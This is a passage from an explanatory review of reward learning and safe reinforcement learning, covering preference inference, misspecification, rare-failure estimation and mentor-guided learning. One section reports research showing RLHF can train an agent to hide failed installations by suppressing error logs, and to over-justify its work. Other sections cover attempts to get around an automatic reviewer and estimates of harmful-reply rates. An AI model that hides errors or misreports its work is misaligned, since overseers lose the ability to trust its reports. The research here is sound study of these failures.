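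Knox and colleagues suggest that people may judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available, rather than by its rewards. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, but most people would probably prefer it. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited judgements based on regret always determine which policies are best. In the gamble, someone judging by regret would approve of gambling whenever a win was worth more than 10, even after seeing a loss. Regret also predicted real people's choices better than reward did in a simulated delivery task. But judging by regret requires people to recognise a good decision, which is harder in tasks they know little about.

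### When the surroundings change

In Jueng's task, not knowing the pit's reward became harmful only on a larger grid. An ambiguity can also become harmful when only the transition probabilities change. Suppose the commuter can either walk, which is worth 4, or take a bus that is equally likely to stop at the library or the gym. If one stop is worth 10 and the other 0, the bus is worth 5 on average, whichever stop is the valuable one. The commuter takes the bus in both cases, and an agent that learned either reward would correctly recommend it.

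Then the timetable changes, and the bus stops at the library 90% of the time. Taking the bus is now worth 9 under one reward and 1 under the other, so an agent that learned the wrong reward would recommend walking.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a method learns from demonstrations alone, the reward it learns may give an action any average value wherever the transitions differ, even slightly, from those in training. The proof relies on rewards that depend on which state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

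Asking the commuter to compare the library with the gym would settle the matter, as would demonstrations under both timetables. If the commuter's noisy choices show that the bus is worth 5 under the old timetable and 9 under the new one, the library must be worth 10 and the gym 0. The 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a general proof from 2022 that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can guarantee good behaviour in new ones, even if they don't fully determine the reward.

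### Wanting the opposite and choosing badly

The cases so far assume that people choose well or make mistakes that follow a known formula. A designer who doesn't know how well people choose faces a much larger ambiguity, which demonstrations from more environments can't remove. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into choices, including all the person's biases.

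Suppose Ana chooses tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. Perhaps she prefers tea and chooses rationally. Perhaps she prefers coffee but is anti-rational, always choosing what she likes least. Or perhaps she has no preference and always takes tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choice every time.

Most people would dismiss two of these explanations at once. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation and a preference for simplicity don't justify doing so:

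1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward and a planner together.
2. Observation can reveal at most the person's policy, which is what they would do in every situation.
3. For any reward, some planner turns it into that policy, so behaviour alone rules out no reward.
4. When several explanations fit equally well, a preference for simplicity favours the one with the shortest description. Here that means the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward.
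5. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
6. Some absurd pairs come close to this limit. A planner that is just a copy of the policy, with a reward of zero, takes little more to describe than the policy. The same is true of a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does.
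7. The sensible pair is more complex, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

If these premises hold, simplicity favours the absurd pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last premise only as a conjecture. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about them. In one experiment, thinking of an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views of what is rational also differ between cultures, and the same person may change their mind when asked again.

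Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. Adding a few instructions to a program that contains the sensible pair can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of any reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if an agent can't rule out any reward, then whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

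### Can psychology settle it?

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such a language degenerate, since any reasonable language should express operations like reversing a sign in a few instructions. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

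Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that copies the policy runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd pairs in the list, but other absurd pairs could divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

A more practical objection is that people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. The theorem shows that we can't learn what people want without assuming something about how they choose, but it doesn't show that useful assumptions are hard to find. Even the weak assumption that people's choices usually serve their goals would rule out Ana's secret love of coffee. But it wouldn't establish whether a smoker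 who keeps trying to quit is making a mistake by smoking or by trying to stop.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision can also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand stays in the game against a confident opponent. She may be relying on her cards because she wants to win, or on his confidence because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same either way, but examining how she decides could show which evidence she used. For a human player, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards.

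Many researchers have therefore built findings from psychology into their models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews models of people who avoid risk, or whose discounting doesn't use the standard constant γ. It also describes an experimental study in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Another group tried to learn from data how people plan and ran into significant practical difficulties.

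### Small errors in the model of a person

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can severely distort the inferred reward.

For example, suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.9, but the designer assumes 0.91. The designer's program could infer a reward of −901 for going to the café and 1,000 for going on to the office. With the assumed discount factor, the route through the café is worth −901 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 9, which fits the commuter's behaviour perfectly. With the real one, it is worth −901 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −1, which is less than the 5 for walking straight to the office, so the error of 0.01 reverses the commuter's apparent preference.

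Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. They proved that for the standard models of behaviour, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. An error about how noisy people's choices are does not have this effect, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

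A small error in the observed behaviour can also lead to a large error in the inferred reward. If someone who slightly prefers tea chooses it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers coffee chooses tea 49.9% of the time, a tiny error in the recorded frequencies reverses the inferred preference. The mistake matters little in this case, but the distance between the two rewards is still large because it depends only on how they rank policies, not on how strong the preferences are.

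These theorems allow rewards of any size, and the example needed rewards of about 1,000 to explain a choice between routes worth 9 and 5. If the designer could rule out rewards above 20, the wrong discount factor would change the value of the café route by at most 0.2. That could still reverse a choice between two nearly equal routes, but the commuter would lose little. The theorems also matter less if the agent only has to copy the commuter. An agent that plans with the wrong discount factor of 0.91 will still go through the café, because the reward was inferred with that same factor. The inferred reward becomes dangerous when someone uses it in a different environment or treats it as a record of what the commuter values.

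### When people see only part of what happened

People who rate an AI system's work often can't see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation, assuming that people fill the gaps with their own beliefs and rate what they think happened. The reward model then learns how good the agent's work looks to them, and more ratings of the same kind only help it predict this more accurately.

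In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The human sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The human dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

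Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the human thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, for a total of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. The human therefore values the log at −2, the average of the two.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
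| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

An honest failure has a total reward of −4 and looks like −4 to the human, whereas a hidden failure has a total of −5 but looks like −2. RLHF therefore trains the agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent increases its apparent reward by making the human overestimate its work. The agent need not intend to deceive, since training favours whatever looks better. In this example, the agent would log its errors only if the human, on seeing a log without errors, thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

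But suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after installing the driver, and the human is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the human values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the human values it correctly, so it looks like the best option. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

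They proved that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that scores best under RLHF but not under the true reward must show at least one of these failures when compared with a policy that scores best under the true reward but not under RLHF.

A designer who knows what the human sees and believes can account for this when fitting the reward. In four tests with simulated humans, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. It failed in the first CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the human considers them equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the feedback, but so does 0 for a success with logging and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. An agent that learned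 the second pair would still suppress errors.

The correction also depends on knowing the human's beliefs, which differ from person to person. If correctly modelled feedback would leave no such ambiguity, small errors about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred value of each episode. This is more encouraging than the results on discounting, but the condition fails in the CUDA example. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies how a wrong model of the environment distorts beliefs about what happened, and so distorts the learned reward.

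Lang and colleagues suggest giving people a full view of some episodes, which costs more, or letting them question the agent about what they can't see. Questions help only if the answers are reliable, and an agent may have an incentive to distort them.

### One reward for people who disagree

Lang and colleagues assume a single human with a fixed reward, but developers usually pool many people's judgements. Pooling causes difficulty when the learning program doesn't know who gave each judgement, as a simple calculation shows. Lang and colleagues cite other work on this case.

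Suppose people compare a recipe that contains peanuts with one that doesn't. Nine in ten slightly prefer the recipe with peanuts and choose it 60% of the time. The others are allergic and almost never choose it. The recipe with peanuts wins 0.9 × 60% = 54% of comparisons. But it would also win 54% if nobody were allergic and everyone had a very slight preference for peanuts. More comparisons would make the 54% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

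A reward model that ignores differences between people would score the peanut recipe about 0.16 points higher. By the same formula, each person without an allergy values it 0.41 points more. If each allergic person values it 10 points less, and the two groups' points are comparable, the peanut recipe is worth 0.63 points less on average (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.63), even though the reward model scores it higher.

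Recording who made each choice and asking each person several times would separate the two groups. An agent could then offer each group a different recipe. If it had to choose one recipe for everyone, the designer would still have to decide how to weigh a severe harm to a few people against a small benefit to many.

### Choosing for the worst case

When feedback leaves several rewards possible, most methods pick one more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead keeps the whole feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback. For each decision the agent could make, the method finds the largest loss under any feasible reward. The agent then makes the decision for which this loss is smallest.

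A test of the idea used a simulated three-lane road, where a person places different values on passing balls, squares and triangles. The program had to estimate how much more the person would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After six demonstrations and comparisons, the feasible rewards implied differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The program chose the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A program that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64.

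The designer can also use the worst-case figure to judge whether the feedback is good enough for the task. Here it wasn't, because the range included both positive and negative numbers, so the designer couldn't even tell which policy the person preferred.

If the task is to output a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case error may be inconsistent with the feedback. Suppose only two rewards are consistent with the feedback, one giving 1 to balls and 0 to squares, and the other giving 0 to balls and 1 to squares. A reward that gives 0.5 to both is inconsistent with the feedback, but its largest possible error is half that of either consistent reward.

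Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. Choosing a policy by the same principle may require a much harder calculation. The guarantee also fails if the true reward is outside the feasible set, as it may be when the designer has the wrong model of how people choose. The designer can allow for imperfect demonstrations by assuming only that their return is within some amount t of the best possible. A larger t makes the set more likely to contain the true reward but widens the range of possible answers. With no assumption about how well people choose, every reward and its opposite would be feasible, so the midpoint would always be zero, however many demonstrations the person gave.

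## Why do rare, costly events escape training and testing?

Even an agent with the right reward can learn the wrong behaviour if the largest penalties almost never occur. Suppose a self-driving van earns 5 for each delivery, and one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash that costs 1,000,000. Crashes cost 10 per trip on average, so the van loses 5 per trip overall. But the chance that 10,000 random test trips include no crash is

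(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

so nine times out of ten, the van earns 5 on every test trip and looks profitable.

### Zero failures in 10,000 tests

The company needs about 300,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. In general, a failure with probability p per trip requires about 3/p trips. One crash is too few to estimate the rate. After k failures, the typical error is about 1/√k of the rate, so reducing it to 10% takes around 100 crashes, or 10 million trips.

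With only 10,000 trips, the estimated cost of crashes is always far off. It is zero nine times in ten, and 100 or more per trip otherwise. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 trips without a crash, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, so crashes could still cost as much as 300 per trip.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one accident bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car at least that far to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying.

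Language model developers often test for rare failures by sampling replies and counting the bad ones. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives a 0.0% rate of attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. They object that "zero is not a rate", because finding no failures only sets an upper limit on the rate, and that limit depends on the number of samples.

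### Crashes the agent never has

An agent that learns from its own experience has the same problem during training. Suppose the van can also take a slower route that earns 3 and never crashes. The fast route is worth −5 on average, so the slow one is better. But if the van tries the fast route 10,000 times, it will probably never crash, and the agent's estimate for that route will settle at 5.

If a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 does crash, it lowers its estimate for that route to about −300,000 and correctly switches to the slow one. But it would have reacted the same way if the chance of a crash were one in a billion, when crashes would reduce the average reward by only 0.001 per trip.

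Uesato and colleagues saw signs that training can miss rare failures when they studied a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. Training took about 300,000 episodes, and the typical trained agent fell once in 110,000. At that rate, an agent would fall only about three times during the whole of training. The agents' reliability didn't improve steadily during training, and the final version was not the safest.

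Some agents learn the whole distribution of returns rather than just the average, but they still need data from the extremes. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual estimate of an extreme return becomes very noisy where outcomes are sparse. By the formula they cite, if losses follow an exponential distribution, an estimate of the loss exceeded in one episode in 1,000 has about 1,000 times the variance of an estimate of the median loss.

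A simulator can help if the designer knows which conditions are dangerous. Suppose one trip in 1,000 is on ice, 1% of icy trips end in a crash, and no other trips do. If the designer makes half of 10,000 simulated trips icy, about 50 of them will end in a crash. Icy trips are now 500 times too common, so the program divides the crash count by 500 and gets the correct rate of 0.1 crashes per 10,000 trips. This method is called importance sampling. Without the correction, the average crash penalty would appear to be 5,000 per trip instead of 10, and an agent trained on these trips would be far too cautious.

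But if the crashes happen in fog, simulating more ice makes them even harder to find. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) make a similar point about large financial portfolios, where it may be unclear which market movements would cause the worst losses.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

An agent that minimises average loss will accept a small chance of a huge loss if the average is low enough. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a more cautious measure, is the mean loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, where the designer chooses the fraction.

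For the van, the worst 1% of trips includes all the crashes, and the other trips in that group cost nothing. The CVaR is therefore

(0.00001 × 1,000,000) / 0.01 = 1,000

For the worst 0.1% it is 10,000, and for all trips it is the ordinary average of 10. Suppose a safety system would prevent every crash but cost 50 per trip. An agent that minimised average cost would reject it, while one that minimised the CVaR of the worst 1% would accept it, because 50 is less than 1,000. (If a crash must never happen even once, CVaR isn't strict enough either.)

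CVaR doesn't solve the sampling problem. The worst 1% of 10,000 test trips is 100 trips. In nine out of ten such tests, none of those trips includes a crash, so the estimated CVaR is zero. Choosing a smaller fraction makes the agent focus on more extreme events but leaves it with even less data about them.

### Estimating extreme losses from moderate ones

Extreme value theory offers a way to use more of the data. The analyst picks a fairly high threshold u and looks at how far losses exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the chance that a loss above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

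(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means a heavy tail, like the reward-model errors that can defeat a KL penalty, and a negative ξ means that losses have a maximum. The analyst fits σ and ξ to the moderately bad losses and uses the curve to estimate the worst ones.

The resulting estimate of CVaR is

u + m × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

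where m is the average excess over the threshold, and s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the fraction that CVaR covers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 losses are above a threshold of 10, by 5 on average. The worst 0.1% of this sample is a single loss, so a direct estimate of CVaR would depend entirely on that one loss. The formula uses all 100, with s = 0.1/0.001 = 100.

The CVaR depends heavily on the shape, ξ. It is about 38 if ξ is close to zero, 81 if ξ is 0.4, and 258 if ξ is 0.8, although the average excess is 5 in all three cases. If ξ is 1 or more, the CVaR is infinite. If the threshold is too low, the curve may not fit the tail, and if it is too high, too few losses remain to estimate the shape.

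The method doesn't work at all for the van, because every trip without a crash has zero loss and there are no moderate losses to learn from. The company could measure near misses instead, for example by recording how close the van came to other vehicles, but it would have to assume that crashes are an extreme form of near misses.

### Hedging against market jumps

Davar and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to use extreme value theory to train agents for general sequential decisions. In their main test, a bank has sold an option, which gives the buyer the right to purchase a stock later at a fixed price. If the stock rises sharply, the bank owes a lot of money. The bank can reduce this risk by trading the stock and other options, but the options are expensive. The agent's only choice is what share of one kind of risk to cancel out, and it tries to minimise the average of the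 worst 0.1% of losses (the CVaR).

The researchers first tried many shares with a million simulated outcomes each, and found that the best was about 0.60, with a CVaR of about 40. They then compared their method with an agent that averaged the worst losses in each sample. With 1,000 simulated outcomes per training step, that average uses only one or two losses. Their method had much smaller errors in both the chosen share and the estimated CVaR, and its advantage was greater with 1,000 outcomes than with 10,000. Neither method settled on the best share, because both are biased in samples of this size.

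This method tested a small change to each of a policy's adjustable numbers separately, so it was slow when there were many. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) removed this limit in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* and trained neural networks to hedge an option on a stock that occasionally jumps in price. The comparison networks had the same design and training data but minimised a CVaR calculated directly from the sample. The table shows the hedging losses, with gains as negative numbers.

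| Test | Measure | Direct CVaR | Extreme value method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary scenarios | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| | Highest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme scenarios | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | Exceeded by 5% | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| | Highest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme scenarios were the roughly 1 in 1,000 in which the bank owed the most on the option. The new method also did better in these scenarios when the researchers varied the training data from 50,000 to 400,000 simulated outcomes. But in a separate comparison of training runs, the two methods ended with a similar CVaR, which both were meant to minimise, on validation data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the result for extreme scenarios doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

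In both studies, the training and test scenarios came from the same market model. If a real market had larger jumps than the simulator, or jumps of a kind the simulator never produced, the fitted curve would contain no information about those jumps. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's program checks whether the curve fits the simulated losses, but a good fit to those doesn't guarantee a good fit to larger ones. The program also keeps its estimate of ξ below 0.5 during training. In the example with 1,000 losses, if the true ξ were 0.8, this limit would reduce the estimated CVaR from 258 to about 105.

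### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. It is hard to train a program to predict when a reliable agent will fail, because there are few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. Their predictor estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

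The program draws thousands of possible starting conditions, tests the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. In a driving simulator, this took a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. That search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken about 77 hours to find a fall.

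The predictor can also speed up estimates of the failure rate. The program tests riskier starting conditions more often and then corrects for this, as in the example with ice. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate, while random testing needed 510,000. The researchers also used the predictor to compare 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random tests, 36 never failed, so those tests could not distinguish between them. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

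The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to the weaker ones. If the final agent has learned a new way to fail, the predictor may rate the conditions that trigger it as safe, and the program will rarely test them. If the program tests the conditions where most falls happen 100 times less often than random testing would, its 10,000 tests reveal no more about those falls than 100 random ones. The correction makes the estimated rate right on average over many repetitions, but almost any single estimate would be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the number of tests, but random tests would probably miss rare failures too.

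### From a thousand prompts to a million

A chatbot may receive millions of times more prompts after release than during testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures at that scale from a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model will produce a particular harmful reply. This probability can be informative even if the model never produces the reply. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such high scores are. They then extend the line to forecast scores for rarer prompts.

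Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 10^(−8) chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^(−4) chance. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the prompt is ten times rarer. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a 10^(−2) chance, and one in 100,000 will have at least a 10^(−1) chance. A test that samples one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would probably find no harmful replies, but the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce one about 10% of the time.

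Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, their method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

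The tests covered increases of up to a factor of 1,000, much smaller than the increase from a typical test to a public release. They also assumed that prompts after release would come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tried the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. One reason is that a test can miss an entire kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts after release will include about 100. The scores for ordinary prompts may contain no information about the rare ones, in which case no method could forecast the failures from the test.

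### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast needs the probability of a harmful reply to each prompt, and measuring this by sampling takes many replies. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply down according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly.

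Their results also show that a single reply can be misleading. When the model Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random replies to each, it had complied at least once with 74%. A simple rephrasing of one request raised the chance of a harmful reply from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.02% to 45%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore greatly understate the risk from another prompt with the same meaning.

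Reichherzer and colleagues start with two versions of a model, from before and after training meant to make a failure rarer. They reverse the effect of that training and exaggerate the reversal until failures become common. They then measure the failure rate and extrapolate back to the real model. With about 1,000 labelled samples, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The tester has to know in advance which failure to look for and have a program that recognises it.

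*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating how likely rare events are in small language models. Some methods often returned zero for the rarest events, while another tended to overestimate them. The method that overestimated could be the best choice when missing a danger was much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Training an agent to fail predictably

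Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the agent so that forecasts about it become more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalise the agent for errors in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. An agent can reduce this penalty by becoming reliably bad. In an early version of a test where a language model had to keep a password secret, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They then allowed only updates that would lower a task's risk.

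The researchers also tested the method on a reinforcement learning agent in gridworlds, where about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually had no such layout, while a deployment set of 1,920 almost always had at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14 and the agent's worst regret by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training on the same layouts reduced the forecast error by about as much, but the new method did better when the researchers also corrected the forecasts for systematic error. Both kinds of training used layouts with traps, so a designer who didn't know that such layouts existed might not get the same improvement.

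## Can an agent avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help?

Unlike an agent in a simulation, an agent that learns in the real world may not survive its first crash, so it can't safely learn by trial and error which actions are fatal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step, while action *b* leads to a state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is always 0. In another world, the two actions are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it chooses *a* first with probability *q*, it expects to lose about (1 − *q*)*T* in reward over *T* steps in the first world and *qT* in the second. One of these losses is always at least *T*/2, so no algorithm can do well in both worlds.

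Kosoy calls a state like this a trap. Most regret guarantees either assume that there are no traps or return the agent to the start after each episode, as Jueng's grid does. Others evaluate the agent only from the state it has reached, so an agent in a trap counts as successful because no agent could do better from there. Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Jueng's agent picks one of four moves at random 30% of the time. If one of those moves were fatal in some cell, the agent would take it on at least 7.5% of its visits to that cell, and its chance of surviving 50 visits would be at most about 2%.

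### Multiplying the chances of survival

Suppose an agent avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.9% in each round. Its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, it would need a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per round, which is too small for ordinary testing to confirm.

Standard guarantees only require the average regret per round to approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has low average regret, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving them all.

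Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use an objective that multiplies. In each round the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's regret is

product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs

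The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its only feedback is the mentor's answers. Unlike the human in the off-switch game, the mentor demonstrates an action and doesn't have to judge the agent's proposals.

The aim is for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. Total regret can shrink as T grows because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful from the start when the run is longer.

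### When asking occasionally is not enough

Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so the agent has to apply the mentor's answers to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation": if the agent copies an action that the mentor would take in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor would treat the smaller one adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe.

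The 2024 paper proves that, even under this assumption, an agent can't be safe in general unless it keeps asking for help. For any algorithm whose rate of queries approaches zero, there are cases where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose this range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, averaging 1 in 40,000, and a coin toss decides which is which. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. If it asks 1,000 times in a million rounds, it has no information about at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them and takes about 450,000 risky actions, so its chance of survival is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

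### Fewer mistakes, and cheaper ones

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "treat the patient if their temperature is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold treats the cooler of two patients but not the warmer one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension is unbounded because the proof uses more and more sections as T grows.

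Plaut and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in one place, a simple algorithm makes both the regret and the rate of queries approach zero. (A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes the condition on the situations.)

The algorithm combines two rules. The first is Hedge, an established learning method that gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following and picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. At random moments the agent asks the mentor what to do, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. This limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do.

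The other rule limits how much risk each departure can add. Before taking the action Hedge proposes, the agent looks for the most similar earlier case in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the distance to that case exceeds a threshold, the agent asks again. With a threshold of 0.1 mm in the X-ray example, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk. A longer run needs a smaller threshold and therefore more questions, but the questions take up a smaller share of the rounds.

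### From survival to reward

Most agents have to do more than survive, so the 2025 paper extends the result to MDPs in which the agent can't leave some states, nothing resets it, and there may be infinitely many states. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. An agent that falls into a trap therefore loses all the reward the mentor would have gone on to earn.

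Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts. One is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent visits. The other is how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. A single wrong step can affect every later state, but each step is worth at most 1, so the damage can't exceed T. They proved that

regret in the MDP ≤ (T + 1) × regret in the catastrophe model

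where the regret on the right adds up the payoffs instead of multiplying them. If it is 0.01 over 10,000 steps, the agent loses about 100 points at most. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP would not guarantee this. The proof works because the algorithm never uses the payoffs, so its safety guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones that track the chance of reaching particular states.

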